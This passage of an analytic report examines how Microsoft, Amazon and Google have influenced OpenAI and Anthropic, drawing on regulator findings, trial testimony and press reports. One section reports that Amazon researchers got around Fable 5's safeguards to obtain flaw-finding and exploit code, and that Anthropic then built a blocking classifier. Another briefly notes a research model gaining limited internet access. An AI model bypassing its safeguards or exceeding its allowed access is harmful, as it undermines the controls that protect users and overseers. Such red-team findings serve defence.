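The test also covers pressure that never leads to an open dispute. The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) notes that the agency may ask whether a company has become less willing to pursue a strategy because it expects a conflict with its investor.

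### Microsoft and OpenAI

The CMA began looking at Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI on December 8, 2023, three weeks after OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman. It suspected, from Microsoft's part in his return, that Microsoft had gone from having material influence over OpenAI to controlling it.

Microsoft acknowledged that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI's policy since 2019. OpenAI at first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither influence nor control. In September 2024 it changed its account. It described Microsoft's position in relation to "five critical inputs", which the CMA redacted, and gave examples of how Microsoft had used these "potential levers". By then OpenAI was planning a restructuring that needed Microsoft's agreement, so it had a reason to draw a regulator's attention to Microsoft's power. However, the CMA also read both companies' internal documents, so it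 did not have to rely on OpenAI's word.

Those documents showed that Microsoft had used its position as OpenAI's largest funder to exert "considerable influence" over commercial policy. The CMA also concluded that supplying OpenAI's compute gave Microsoft a way to put significant pressure on it. Most of the examples are blacked out, but parts of a few remain. In early 2023 OpenAI approached Microsoft about working with a software company whose product competed with one of Microsoft's. The collaboration did not go ahead, and the other company apparently built its product on OpenAI's ordinary API instead. It is unclear from the published text whether Microsoft objected or OpenAI lost interest.

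In October 2024, a year before the two companies settled, OpenAI also told the CMA that Microsoft had an incentive to use a right it held over the restructuring to increase its influence. The CMA regarded the right as ordinary investor protection, but thought the way Microsoft might have used it was "consistent with a high degree of influence". This supports the 2025 press reports that Microsoft was bargaining with its consent, and shows that OpenAI was worried about this well before the deadline approached.

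OpenAI had also acted against Microsoft's interests. It found new investors and compute suppliers, and in August 2023 it began competing for Microsoft's existing customers by launching a version of ChatGPT for large companies. Microsoft seems to have been content for OpenAI to make a deal with Apple.

The CMA concluded in March 2025 that Microsoft had "a high degree of material influence" but could not determine OpenAI's commercial policy. It relied particularly on recent changes that had made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft for compute. Six weeks before the decision, for example, Microsoft had lost its exclusive right to supply new capacity. The conclusion applies to the partnership as it stood in March 2025, and the CMA gave no separate answer for 2023, when Microsoft was still OpenAI's only compute supplier.

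Because Microsoft had not moved up a level of control, the CMA had no merger to review. It was also too late to review the influence Microsoft had acquired in 2019, since the law generally gives the CMA four months after a deal closes or its main facts become known. Officials had not thought the 2019 investment worth investigating because OpenAI was selling nothing in Britain. The CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* page lists the formal inquiry as opening on March 4, 2025, and closing the next day, after about 15 months of preliminary work.

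### Google, Amazon and Anthropic

A side letter, first signed in October 2022, gave Google its own right to be consulted by Anthropic and to advise its management on "significant business issues". The CMA learned of the letter only in April 2024, while examining Amazon's partnership with Anthropic.

The CMA decided in November 2024 that Google did not have even material influence over Anthropic. Google had no votes and no seat on its board, and its agreements to supply compute and sell Claude were not exclusive. Other investors had the same or similar rights to be consulted, which made it harder to argue that Google's letter gave it special power. The CMA also reviewed many internal documents and found no sign of influence by other means. Anthropic's sales in Britain were also below the £70 million needed to meet one of the tests for a review.

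The CMA's conclusion is the best official evidence that a cloud company can own a large stake in a lab without having much say in its business, but it concerned a much smaller relationship than today's. Google's publicly reported investment was then about $2.55 billion, and Anthropic had reportedly promised to spend at least $3 billion on Google's cloud. Anthropic now owes Google more than $120 billion at minimum. The CMA lists dependence on a supplier as a possible source of influence, so it might reach a different conclusion today.

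The CMA had already closed the Amazon–Anthropic case on September 27, 2024, because Anthropic's British business was too small to qualify for merger review. It therefore did not have to decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic.

### The attempt to make Google sell its AI stakes

The US Justice Department came closer than any other authority to separating an investor from a lab. In August 2024 a federal court ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. That November the department proposed that Google sell its interests in AI companies that might compete with search, which would have included its stake in Anthropic.

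The department dropped this demand in March 2025, citing the risk of unintended consequences in a fast-changing industry, and asked instead for advance notice of Google's future AI investments. The judge's September 2025 remedies decision did not require a sale, and Google has since invested far more in Anthropic. Because the department wanted to keep search open to new competitors, it could have won the sale without showing that Google had ever influenced a decision at Anthropic. Its choice to drop the demand is therefore not evidence about Google's influence either way.

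### What Nadella said about Microsoft's rights

In his lawsuit, Musk accused OpenAI, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves, and accused Microsoft of helping with the breach. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in the case on May 11, 2026, and gave his most detailed public account of the partnership.

Luciano-Adams reported that the 2023 agreement let Microsoft place 20 employees inside OpenAI for the first three years. After that, the number could grow with OpenAI's staff, although accounts of the formula differ slightly. Piedmont Exedra described it as one Microsoft employee for every ten OpenAI employees, which would allow 400 in a lab of 4,000. Luciano-Adams reported that Nadella acknowledged that one in ten of OpenAI's engineers would work for Microsoft. Neither report gives the number Microsoft actually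 placed.

Delaying a model because of a safety problem would affect its commercial use, so Microsoft could perhaps have joined discussions about a delay under its right to participate in "major decisions". But that right to participate is weaker than a right to refuse, and the reports of Nadella's testimony don't mention Microsoft ever using it.

Microsoft's 2019 and 2021 agreements with OpenAI let it appoint a director to OpenAI's nonprofit board, according to the CMA, but it never did so, and the 2023 agreement contained no such right. Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist, sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI for more than three years, until March 2023, though not as Microsoft's appointee.

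Musk's lawyer also asked about a November 2023 interview in which Nadella told the journalist Kara Swisher, speaking of OpenAI, that Microsoft was "below them, above them" and "around them". Nadella replied that he was talking about technology, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. He said that if OpenAI collapsed, Microsoft would still have a stake in the AI that the companies were developing. The American Bazaar reported that he had wanted to assure customers they could count on Microsoft.

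The rest of the interview supports this explanation. Nadella was describing what Microsoft could do if OpenAI disappeared. "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data", the FTC's staff quote him as saying. He was claiming that Microsoft could manage without OpenAI, not that it directed OpenAI. But being able to manage without OpenAI gave Microsoft a strong bargaining position, which it was using when Nadella made the remark.

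### Five days in November 2023

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Altman. Its members relied partly on a report by Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, which accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating a bad environment for developing AGI safely. The CMA found that the decision had nothing to do with Microsoft. Most of the sequence below is based on the CMA's account, and the description of the November 18 legal paperwork is based on documents shown at the trial.

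| Date | OpenAI | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, November 17 | The board votes 4–0 to fire Altman and removes Brockman as a director | Learns of the firing less than an hour before the public |
| Saturday, November 18 | – | Nadella has lawyers prepare paperwork for a new company that could employ people leaving OpenAI |
| Sunday, November 19 | – | Announces late in the evening that it has hired Altman to lead a new AI research lab, a Microsoft subsidiary |
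| Monday, November 20 | A large majority of employees threaten to resign and join Microsoft unless the board reinstates Altman and steps down | – |
| Tuesday, November 21 | Announces at about 10 p.m. Pacific time that Altman will return and that most of the board will change | Confirms publicly at about 6:30 a.m. that it will hire any OpenAI employee who wants to come |
| Wednesday, November 29 | Altman's return and the board changes take effect | – |

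Nadella testified that he made the offers because he feared a mass departure. He did not want employees to start a separate company or to "get picked off by these recruiters", Luciano-Adams reported. He also wanted to keep them from joining Google or Musk's company xAI.

Microsoft had a license to OpenAI's technology and ran its computers, so OpenAI employees who moved to the new Microsoft subsidiary could probably have continued much of their work within weeks. Other companies could not offer this. Google could have paid them just as well, but they would have had to leave OpenAI's models behind.

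### Whether the offer brought Altman back

Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to fire Altman, testified that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus" for the board. She said it made the employees' threat to leave much more credible, which gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back. The timing fits her account. Employees signed their petition the day after Microsoft announced Altman's new lab, and they said they would go to Microsoft.

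Witnesses gave different accounts of what Nadella had asked for. Tasha McCauley, another director, recalled that he "wanted to restore things" to how they had been, while Nadella said he never demanded that the board reinstate Altman, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Testifies In OpenAI Trial*, which relays a CNBC report. Both could be right, since Nadella could have expressed a wish without making a demand. The difference may not have mattered much, because the offer put pressure on the board regardless of what he said to it.

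There is also good evidence that Microsoft did not act alone. OpenAI's employees and executives organized the petition, and Altman and his team negotiated directly with the board, which had very little contact with Microsoft. Sutskever, who had voted to fire Altman, said he changed his mind because he feared the turmoil would destroy OpenAI. He testified that his call for Altman's return was "a Hail Mary", according to Piedmont Exedra.

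The witnesses had reasons to favor one version. Toner and McCauley had lost, and it was more comfortable to blame outside pressure than to conclude that they had misjudged their own staff. Nadella was testifying for a company accused of helping Altman break a trust. The CMA had less at stake and could read messages written at the time. It called Microsoft "an influential actor, rather than a driver" of events, but added that the board might not have reinstated Altman without Microsoft's active support.

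A backer with the same resources but no wishes of its own would not have prepared a new company overnight. OpenAI's employees would still have been angry, and many could have found jobs elsewhere, as Nadella feared. But they would have had to split up among several companies or join a start-up with no models or computers. Some would have hesitated, and the board could have waited to see how many left.

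Microsoft almost certainly could not have brought Altman back without the staff revolt, since it had no vote on OpenAI's board and no contractual right to choose its chief executive. The revolt might have succeeded without Microsoft, but it would probably have taken longer and could well have failed. Microsoft's offer strengthened the revolt and may have decided the outcome.

Microsoft put pressure on OpenAI's board by offering jobs to OpenAI's employees, not by withholding compute, money or sales, its main channels of leverage. Its license and data centers made the offer attractive. A contract between two companies does not easily prevent this, because employees are free to leave. A board that defies both its investor and most of its staff remains exposed to the same pressure.

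### Microsoft's part in choosing the new board

Altman and other OpenAI insiders asked Nadella for his views on possible directors. GeekWire reported that he opposed Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board in March 2024. Nadella said the board could have ignored him.

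Musk's lawyers argued that Microsoft had in effect chosen the people who control OpenAI. The CMA found that OpenAI consulted Microsoft indirectly, through Altman, but that Microsoft's role "was not decisive". Bret Taylor, who became OpenAI's chair, testified that the outgoing directors formally appointed the new ones.

Nadella said he had "proposed mostly general business leaders". "I didn't think the challenge was safety," he said, according to Luciano-Adams. He thought OpenAI needed directors mature enough to keep it from falling apart. Toner and McCauley, the two directors who resigned, were among those who had fired Altman partly over safety. Microsoft's known objections to candidates were about competition, so there is no evidence that it tried to remove people who cared about safety. But it helped restore Altman as chief executive, and it then recommended new directors for qualifications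 other than a concern for safety.

Microsoft gained a non-voting observer seat on OpenAI's new board in December 2023 and gave it up in July 2024, while regulators were examining the partnership.

### The verdict

Musk sought about $150 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft. On May 18, 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that he had sued too late. He had not filed until 2024. California's time limits were three years for a breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit After Jury Says He Sued ‘Too Late’*.

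The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict the same day, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because timing was a question of fact, and said she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot", according to Fortune (2026).

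Accounts differ on how the jury handled the claim against Microsoft. eWeek reported that jurors rejected it for the same reason as the other claims. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reported that they never had to reach it, because they had already found that the underlying claims were filed too late. Law360's version is more specific and probably correct. Either way, nobody decided whether Microsoft had helped OpenAI betray its mission, and no later ruling appears to have addressed it. The trial's useful evidence is its testimony and documents, which the verdict neither confirmed nor rejected.

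### Why none of them measured influence over safety

To understand the market, the FTC asked each company to describe its influence over its partner's decisions about launching and dropping products, setting prices, granting access, and hiring and assigning staff. That would have covered a lab delaying a launch for more testing, but FTC staff reported no such case. They did mention safety in their account of Microsoft's observer seat. After Microsoft gave up the seat, a company spokesperson said that regular meetings would "ensure stronger collaboration across safety and security". Staff did not report what anyone discussed at those meetings.

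The CMA had to judge Microsoft's influence over OpenAI's commercial policy. OpenAI told it in December 2023 that OpenAI alone decided which models to develop and how to divide its resources among research and training, safety work and commercial products. This is the most direct statement on the subject in the official documents, but OpenAI made it while arguing that Microsoft had no material influence, a position Microsoft did not share. The CMA accepted that OpenAI chose its own models and research, but did not report checking the claim about safety work.

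Even if that claim was true, Microsoft could affect how much compute OpenAI had to divide. If Microsoft had delivered a tenth less than OpenAI expected, OpenAI would still have decided whether to cut compute for products, training or safety research, but Microsoft would have caused the shortage. A regulator looking for instructions from Microsoft about safety would have found none, even if OpenAI had cut safety research.

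The court in Oakland had to decide whether OpenAI's leaders had broken a promise to a charity, and ultimately whether Musk had sued in time. Safety came up mainly as Musk's stated reason for founding OpenAI and as one of the board's reasons for firing Altman. The judge also barred most questions to Nadella and Taylor about the attorneys general of California and Delaware, Courthouse News reported, although California's attorney general had obtained safety commitments from OpenAI in 2025.

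An investigator with the same legal powers could measure this kind of influence. The CMA used documents from OpenAI and Microsoft to trace what became of OpenAI's proposed work with Microsoft's competitor. An investigator could do the same for a lab's delayed release or shortened safety test. Holyoak came closest to proposing such an inquiry when she suggested examining whether contracts between cloud companies and labs contain "design requirements" that change what consumers see. Her concern was free speech, but the same search would reveal any terms about a model's safeguards.

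## Decisions in which the investors took part or were overruled

Microsoft has changed some of OpenAI's business decisions. But there is no documented case of Microsoft, Amazon or Google using shares, contracts or compute to block or force the release of a lab's model. Two episodes come close. In 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4 on users in India before a joint safety board had reviewed it, and in June 2026 a warning from Amazon helped bring about a US government order that took Anthropic's newest models offline.

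### OpenAI's failed purchase of Windsurf

In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy Windsurf, a start-up whose software helps programmers write code, for $3 billion. Windsurf competed with Microsoft's GitHub Copilot. The 2023 partnership agreement gave Microsoft access to all of OpenAI's technology, including anything OpenAI acquired, according to Axios' *Microsoft and OpenAI play high-stakes tug-of-war* (2025). Unless Microsoft agreed to an exception, it would get access to Windsurf's technology too.

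Windsurf's executives also objected to sharing information about their product with Microsoft, according to Thurrott's *Thanks, Microsoft! Google Snags Top Windsurf Talent After Nixed OpenAI Deal*. OpenAI asked Microsoft for an exception. Microsoft had granted one for io, the designer Jony Ive's hardware start-up, because it had no plans to sell AI devices to consumers. It refused one for Windsurf, although OpenAI had suggested that both companies might avoid trouble with regulators if Microsoft, which already owned GitHub, did without Windsurf's technology.

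OpenAI's exclusive right to negotiate with Windsurf expired in July. Google then paid $2.4 billion for a non-exclusive license to Windsurf's technology and hired its chief executive, a co-founder and some of its researchers. Days later Cognition, another coding start-up, announced that it would buy the rest of the company, according to ITPro's *OpenAI's plan to acquire AI coding startup Windsurf ended in disaster*.

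Thurrott writes that Microsoft "refused to authorize the transaction", which implies that it could forbid the purchase. Axios describes a narrower right to insist on access to Windsurf's technology. OpenAI could still have bought the company on those terms, but the purchase would have been less valuable. If Windsurf's executives would not sell on those terms, however, Microsoft's insistence on access worked as a veto.

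None of the companies has confirmed that Microsoft caused the deal to fail. Nusca (2025) reported in *Google beats OpenAI to the Windsurf punch* that an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed only that the exclusivity period had expired. The Wall Street Journal's account of the standoff, which Siegler quotes, relied on unnamed sources, and *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding* attributes the collapse only "partly" to Microsoft's rights. Windsurf's founders may also have preferred Google's offer. Still, a backer with the same money and no coding product would have had little reason to refuse the exception, and OpenAI would probably have completed the purchase.

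### Complaints about compute

OpenAI wanted more computing power than Microsoft was willing to promise. *AI Bromance Turns Turbulent*, which summarizes a New York Times report, lists demands for resources among the causes of strain between the companies. In 2025 The Decoder reported that Microsoft had not fully committed to OpenAI's data center projects.

A supplier can slow a lab down without refusing its requests. If a lab expects 100,000 chips in March and gets them in September, its next model may be six months late. Outsiders cannot tell from the delivery date whether the supplier was cautious with its money, short of electricity or unhappy with the lab. OpenAI's losses gave Microsoft a financial reason for caution, and a backer with no interest in influencing OpenAI's strategy might also have hesitated.

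OpenAI got around the problem by turning to other suppliers, but only after it had made a new Azure commitment in exchange for an end to Microsoft's exclusive rights. Microsoft's control of supply therefore cost OpenAI money and probably slowed it down. No public account identifies a model that OpenAI delayed or a safety test that it shortened because Microsoft had not delivered enough chips.

### Microsoft's move to Claude and its own models

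Microsoft built its Copilot assistants on OpenAI's models, which made it a major distributor of them. In 2025 it began using other companies' models in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for office work. GeekWire reported that Microsoft launched Copilot Cowork, which runs on Anthropic's Claude, on March 9, 2026.

Microsoft is also training models that could replace OpenAI's and Anthropic's. On October 15, 2026, it announced that it had finished the first stage of training MAI-Base-2, which took 38 days on 16,000 Nvidia chips. Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, told staff that MAI-Base-2 beat the model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 with about a quarter of the computing resources, according to *Microsoft’s AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI’s* (Ehsan, 2026). Microsoft still had to turn MAI-Base-2 into a usable product and had not set a release date.

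OpenAI presumably wanted Microsoft to keep using its models, but is not known to have had any right to insist. Microsoft's motive seems to have been mainly financial. Its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, called the use of several models "a margin improvement opportunity", and Ehsan explains that when Microsoft's own model answers a question, the company keeps the money it would otherwise pay a partner. This reasoning may now apply more to Claude than to OpenAI's models, because in April 2026 Microsoft stopped owing OpenAI a share of the revenue from reselling OpenAI's products.

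Each time Microsoft moves a product to another model, OpenAI has less that it can threaten to withhold in negotiations, and it loses some of the customers it reached through Microsoft. But OpenAI is not known to have changed any decision about training, testing or release to keep Microsoft's business.

### The joint safety board and the test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021, which Microsoft described in a 2023 statement of its AI safety policies. Models that reached capability thresholds set by the two companies had to be reviewed by the board before their first release or their use in another product. The board reviewed several models, including GPT-4. This gave Microsoft an early look at OpenAI's most capable models and a part in judging them, and it gave OpenAI some say in how Microsoft used them. The board is not known to have stopped a release.

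In 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine without telling users. The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead without the board's clearance, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. The reporters used internal documents and more than 100 interviews.

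Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, confirmed part of this account when she testified in Musk's lawsuit. She said that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India before the board evaluated it, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Campbell did not think this model posed a huge risk, but she objected because she thought OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful."

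OpenAI wanted a delay but could not enforce one. Microsoft already had a license to the technology and the computers to run it, so it could bring the model to the public without OpenAI's agreement, even if OpenAI postponed its own product. In this respect, Microsoft's power was as strong as a veto over OpenAI's decision to wait.

The test had little practical effect, because Microsoft exposed some users to GPT-4 only a few months before OpenAI released it in March 2023. OpenAI is not known to have penalized Microsoft for the test, and it accepted another $10 billion from the company in 2023. The evidence that the test came before the review is strong and includes sworn testimony, but the claim that OpenAI advised against the test depends on the magazine's reporting.

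### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department. The department later asked AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted two exceptions, for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. On February 26, 2026, a day before the department's deadline, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede" to the demand (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards*). President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. The designation kept the armed forces and contractors doing Pentagon work from using its models.

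Amazon did not publicly take Anthropic's side. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, met Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth while Hegseth was threatening the designation. *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* (Albergotti, 2026) cites two people briefed on the meeting who said Jassy declined to support Anthropic when it came up. *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Jassy also discussed the dispute with Amodei, but neither has disclosed what he said. An industry group that includes Amazon wrote to the department to express concern about such a designation, but its letter did not name Anthropic.

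Other investors were more willing to criticize Amodei, but only anonymously. They told Reuters they supported Anthropic and wanted it to find a solution with the department. Some were frustrated that Amodei had antagonized officials, and a person briefed on the matter called it "an ego and diplomacy problem". Others thought Amodei could no longer back down without alienating employees and customers who admired the refusal. Some investors contacted people they knew in the administration.

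Amazon, Google and Microsoft had more power over the outcome as resellers of Claude than as shareholders. Hegseth had said that every government contractor would have to stop using Anthropic's technology in any part of its business. All three companies are government contractors. If they had accepted his position, they might have had to remove Claude from marketplaces that bring in more than 40% of Anthropic's revenue.

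Microsoft, Google and Amazon chose a narrower reading of the law. Microsoft's lawyers concluded that it could keep offering Claude to everyone except the Defense Department, a spokesperson told CNN. Google and Amazon said they would also keep offering Claude for work unrelated to the department, according to *Tech giants say Anthropic tools will remain available for nondefense work* (2026). Anthropic was interpreting the law the same way, but its customers were more likely to believe that interpretation once three companies with far more government business agreed.

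Microsoft went further than Amazon or Google. On March 10 it asked a federal judge in San Francisco to temporarily block the designation. Its brief supported both of Anthropic's exceptions and complained that the Pentagon had given itself six months to stop using Claude but expected contractors to change their products immediately. Microsoft was also protecting its own business, since it had launched Copilot Cowork the day before and Anthropic had promised to spend at least $30 billion on Azure. GeekWire noted that Amazon, which had invested far more in Anthropic, had not publicly commented on the lawsuit.

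The department had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate legal powers. In August a judge in San Francisco ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Press Rundown, 2026, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*). Anthropic said it was considering a further challenge, and it is not known to have given up either exception.

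No investor is known to have threatened to withhold money, chips or sales over Anthropic's refusal. In April, about two months after the refusal, Amazon and Google promised Anthropic tens of billions of dollars more. This is good evidence that they will put up with a safety policy that brings a lab into conflict with the government. But the policy cost them little, because the contract was worth $200 million, while Anthropic's annualized revenue had risen by about $5 billion in a few weeks, to $19 billion. Amazon might react differently to a policy that sharply reduced Anthropic's sales to businesses or its purchases of compute.

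### Amazon's warning about Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It is based on the same model as Mythos 5, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 has stronger safeguards so that the public can use it. Researchers at Amazon got around the safeguards and had Fable 5 identify several flaws and, in one case, write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

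Amazon told Anthropic about the finding, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On June 11, Jassy mentioned it to White House officials during a call arranged for another purpose. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day.

Accounts of the next day differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. that gave it 90 minutes to take down Fable and Mythos but no details of the threat (Axios, *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an order barring foreign nationals from both models, even inside the United States. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone that evening.

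The government lifted the restrictions on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique Amazon had found. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic had tested several weaker models, including some from other companies, and found that they could identify the same flaws. It therefore ended up with stricter safeguards than it had thought necessary.

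Amazon's warning seems to have set off the order, but the government might have acted without it. At least five other companies called officials on June 11 and 12. The National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before the launch, Herrera and Nolan reported. Officials already distrusted Anthropic because the company had given about 50 more organizations access to its earlier Mythos model after the government had approved a shorter list. One of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China.

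Amazon's aim is unclear. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from other labs, and no report says that he asked for an export order. Analysts quoted in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) pointed out that Amazon sells rival models and trains its own, so a setback for Anthropic might help it. However, Anthropic had accounted for more than half of Amazon's record profit in the previous quarter. Concern about hacking explains why Jassy spoke to Bessent at least as well as rivalry does.

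Amazon did not use its shares, its chips or its payments to Anthropic as leverage. Another large company with the same finding and access to officials could have given the same warning, and the government had the power to block the models. But this is the only known case in which an investor's action helped remove a lab's model from the market. The warning also led to more caution, whereas people who worry about investors usually expect them to press for faster releases.

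### OpenAI's pauses in training

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026. On August 18 it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). From September 20 to October 1 it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

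There is no public sign that Microsoft, Amazon or SoftBank asked for or objected to either pause. OpenAI apparently did not need their permission, which fits the disclosed contract terms.

Both pauses were short enough for an investor to ignore. Eleven days of compute cost OpenAI about $450 million, based on PitchBook's estimate of its committed spending for 2026, and OpenAI could still use much of that capacity to serve customers. A six-month pause would be much harder for investors to ignore, because OpenAI would probably miss at least one generation of models, and they would have time to organize a response.

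### The Paris Call

On November 9, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, along with six countries and eight other companies. Microsoft signed too, but Google did not, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The signers promise to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate".

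Anthropic therefore took a public position on safety that Google, one of its largest investors and suppliers, declined to take, which is mild evidence of independence. But the Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, so Google had little reason to care whether Anthropic signed. OpenAI's signature is even weaker evidence, because Microsoft also signed and Google has no reported stake in OpenAI.

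### What the record leaves out

Most of what outsiders know about these decisions comes from leaks, lawsuits and public quarrels. If an investor and a lab settle a disagreement in a phone call, outsiders may never learn of it. Amazon said of its conversations with governments about security risks that "we don't share the details of these discussions." One investor told Albergotti that Anthropic had asked it to say nothing about the Pentagon dispute, so investors' silence about the dispute did not always mean indifference.

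Even important events can stay hidden for years, and Campbell testified about the test in India more than three years after it happened. Nadella's objection to Diane Greene came out because Musk's lawyers obtained his text messages with Microsoft's technology chief, People Matters reported. No lawsuit has made Amazon's or Google's files on Anthropic public in the same way, and the CMA last reviewed internal documents about Google and Anthropic in 2024. Fewer conflicts are known at Anthropic, which may be partly because outsiders have read so little of its correspondence.

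Decisions that a lab changed because it expected an investor to object are even harder to find. After the Windsurf deal failed, OpenAI had good reason to check whether Microsoft would claim the technology of the next company OpenAI wanted to buy. If OpenAI dropped a purchase over this concern before making an offer, Microsoft never had to refuse and may not have known. A lab's managers could also drop a safety policy because they expect an investor to dislike it.

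There is no known case in which an investor blocked a release, but some cases may have stayed secret. Suppose each had a one-in-five chance of becoming public. The chance that all of them stayed secret would be about 51% (0.8³) if there had been three, and about 11% if there had been ten. The one-in-five figure is a guess, and the true chance might be higher because many employees would know about a blocked release. On these numbers, the lack of a known case is decent evidence against frequent interference but weak evidence against an occasional instance.

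Leaks can also exaggerate an investor's power. While OpenAI and Microsoft were negotiating in 2025, OpenAI's executives benefited from stories that portrayed Microsoft as an obstacle. A lab may also find it convenient to blame an investor for a deal that failed for several reasons. This bias mainly affects commercial disputes, where one side wants the public or a regulator to know about the conflict, since neither side has much reason to leak an agreement to shorten a safety test.

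### The cases compared

The grades in the table refer to power that the investor actually showed in the case, which may be less than it had.

| Case | What happened | Grade of power shown | Evidence that the investor changed the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windsurf, 2025 | OpenAI's purchase failed after Microsoft refused an exception | Higher cost, and in effect a block | Fairly strong, but mostly from unnamed sources |
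| Compute supply, to 2025 | OpenAI turned to other suppliers | Higher cost, and probably delay | Moderate; no delayed model identified |
| Microsoft's use of other models, 2025–2026 | Microsoft moved some products to Claude and trained its own models | Higher cost, through lost sales | None for OpenAI's decisions on training or release |
| Joint safety board, from 2021 | The companies reviewed models together | Early knowledge | None; no known case of a stopped release |
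| GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | Microsoft went ahead before the board's review | Equivalent to a block, because OpenAI could not enforce a delay | Strong on the timing; weaker on OpenAI's advice against the test |
| Pentagon terms, 2026 | Anthropic refused, and the cloud companies kept selling Claude for other work | None shown | No sign that an investor changed Anthropic's position |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | The government forced a withdrawal after Amazon's warning | None through Amazon's investment or contracts; the government blocked the models | Good for the timing; weak for whether the order would have come anyway |
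| OpenAI's pauses, August–October 2026 | OpenAI stopped some training and resumed it | None shown | No reported role for an investor |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Anthropic signed and Google did not | None shown | No sign of influence, but a very easy test |

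## Which side could afford to walk away

Few of the disputes so far have involved an open threat. An unspoken threat has force only if the company behind it could survive carrying it out, which outsiders can now partly judge from published accounts. Microsoft, Amazon and Google could each survive losing a lab, though at great expense. Anthropic could not quickly replace all its compute, but it has enough cash to pay for a long pause in training. OpenAI has published no comparable accounts and looks weaker.

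### How outside options divide the gains

The mathematician John Nash asked in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) how two parties will divide the gains from a deal that benefits both. He listed conditions that a reasonable division should meet. For example, it should waste nothing, and it should treat parties in identical positions equally. Only one division meets all his conditions. Each party first gets the value of its outside option, meaning what it would have without the deal, and then a share of whatever the deal adds. If the gains are in money and the parties are otherwise alike, they split that addition equally:

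- Lab's share = *a* + ½(*S* − *a* − *b*)
- Cloud company's share = *b* + ½(*S* − *a* − *b*)

Here *S* is the total value of working together, *a* is the lab's outside option and *b* is the cloud company's. Later versions of the model replace the half with another fraction if one side is more patient or has some other advantage.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a lab and a cloud company can earn $100 billion together. Without a deal, the lab would earn $30 billion and the cloud company $20 billion. The deal therefore adds $50 billion, and if they split that equally, the lab gets $55 billion and the cloud company $45 billion. If the lab then finds a second supplier and could earn $50 billion without the deal, the deal adds only $30 billion. An equal split now gives the lab $65 billion, which is $10 billion more than before, even though it has bought nothing from the second supplier.

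Ken Binmore, Ariel Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky showed in 1986 that when a dispute is likely to be temporary, the parties' incomes during the standoff can matter more in Nash's formula than what they would earn after a permanent break. Cash therefore strengthens a lab's position by letting the lab wait.

### Why suppliers insist on minimum payments

A company that invests in something only one partner can use has less bargaining power with that partner once it has spent the money. Economists call this the hold-up problem, which Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian described in a well-known 1978 paper.

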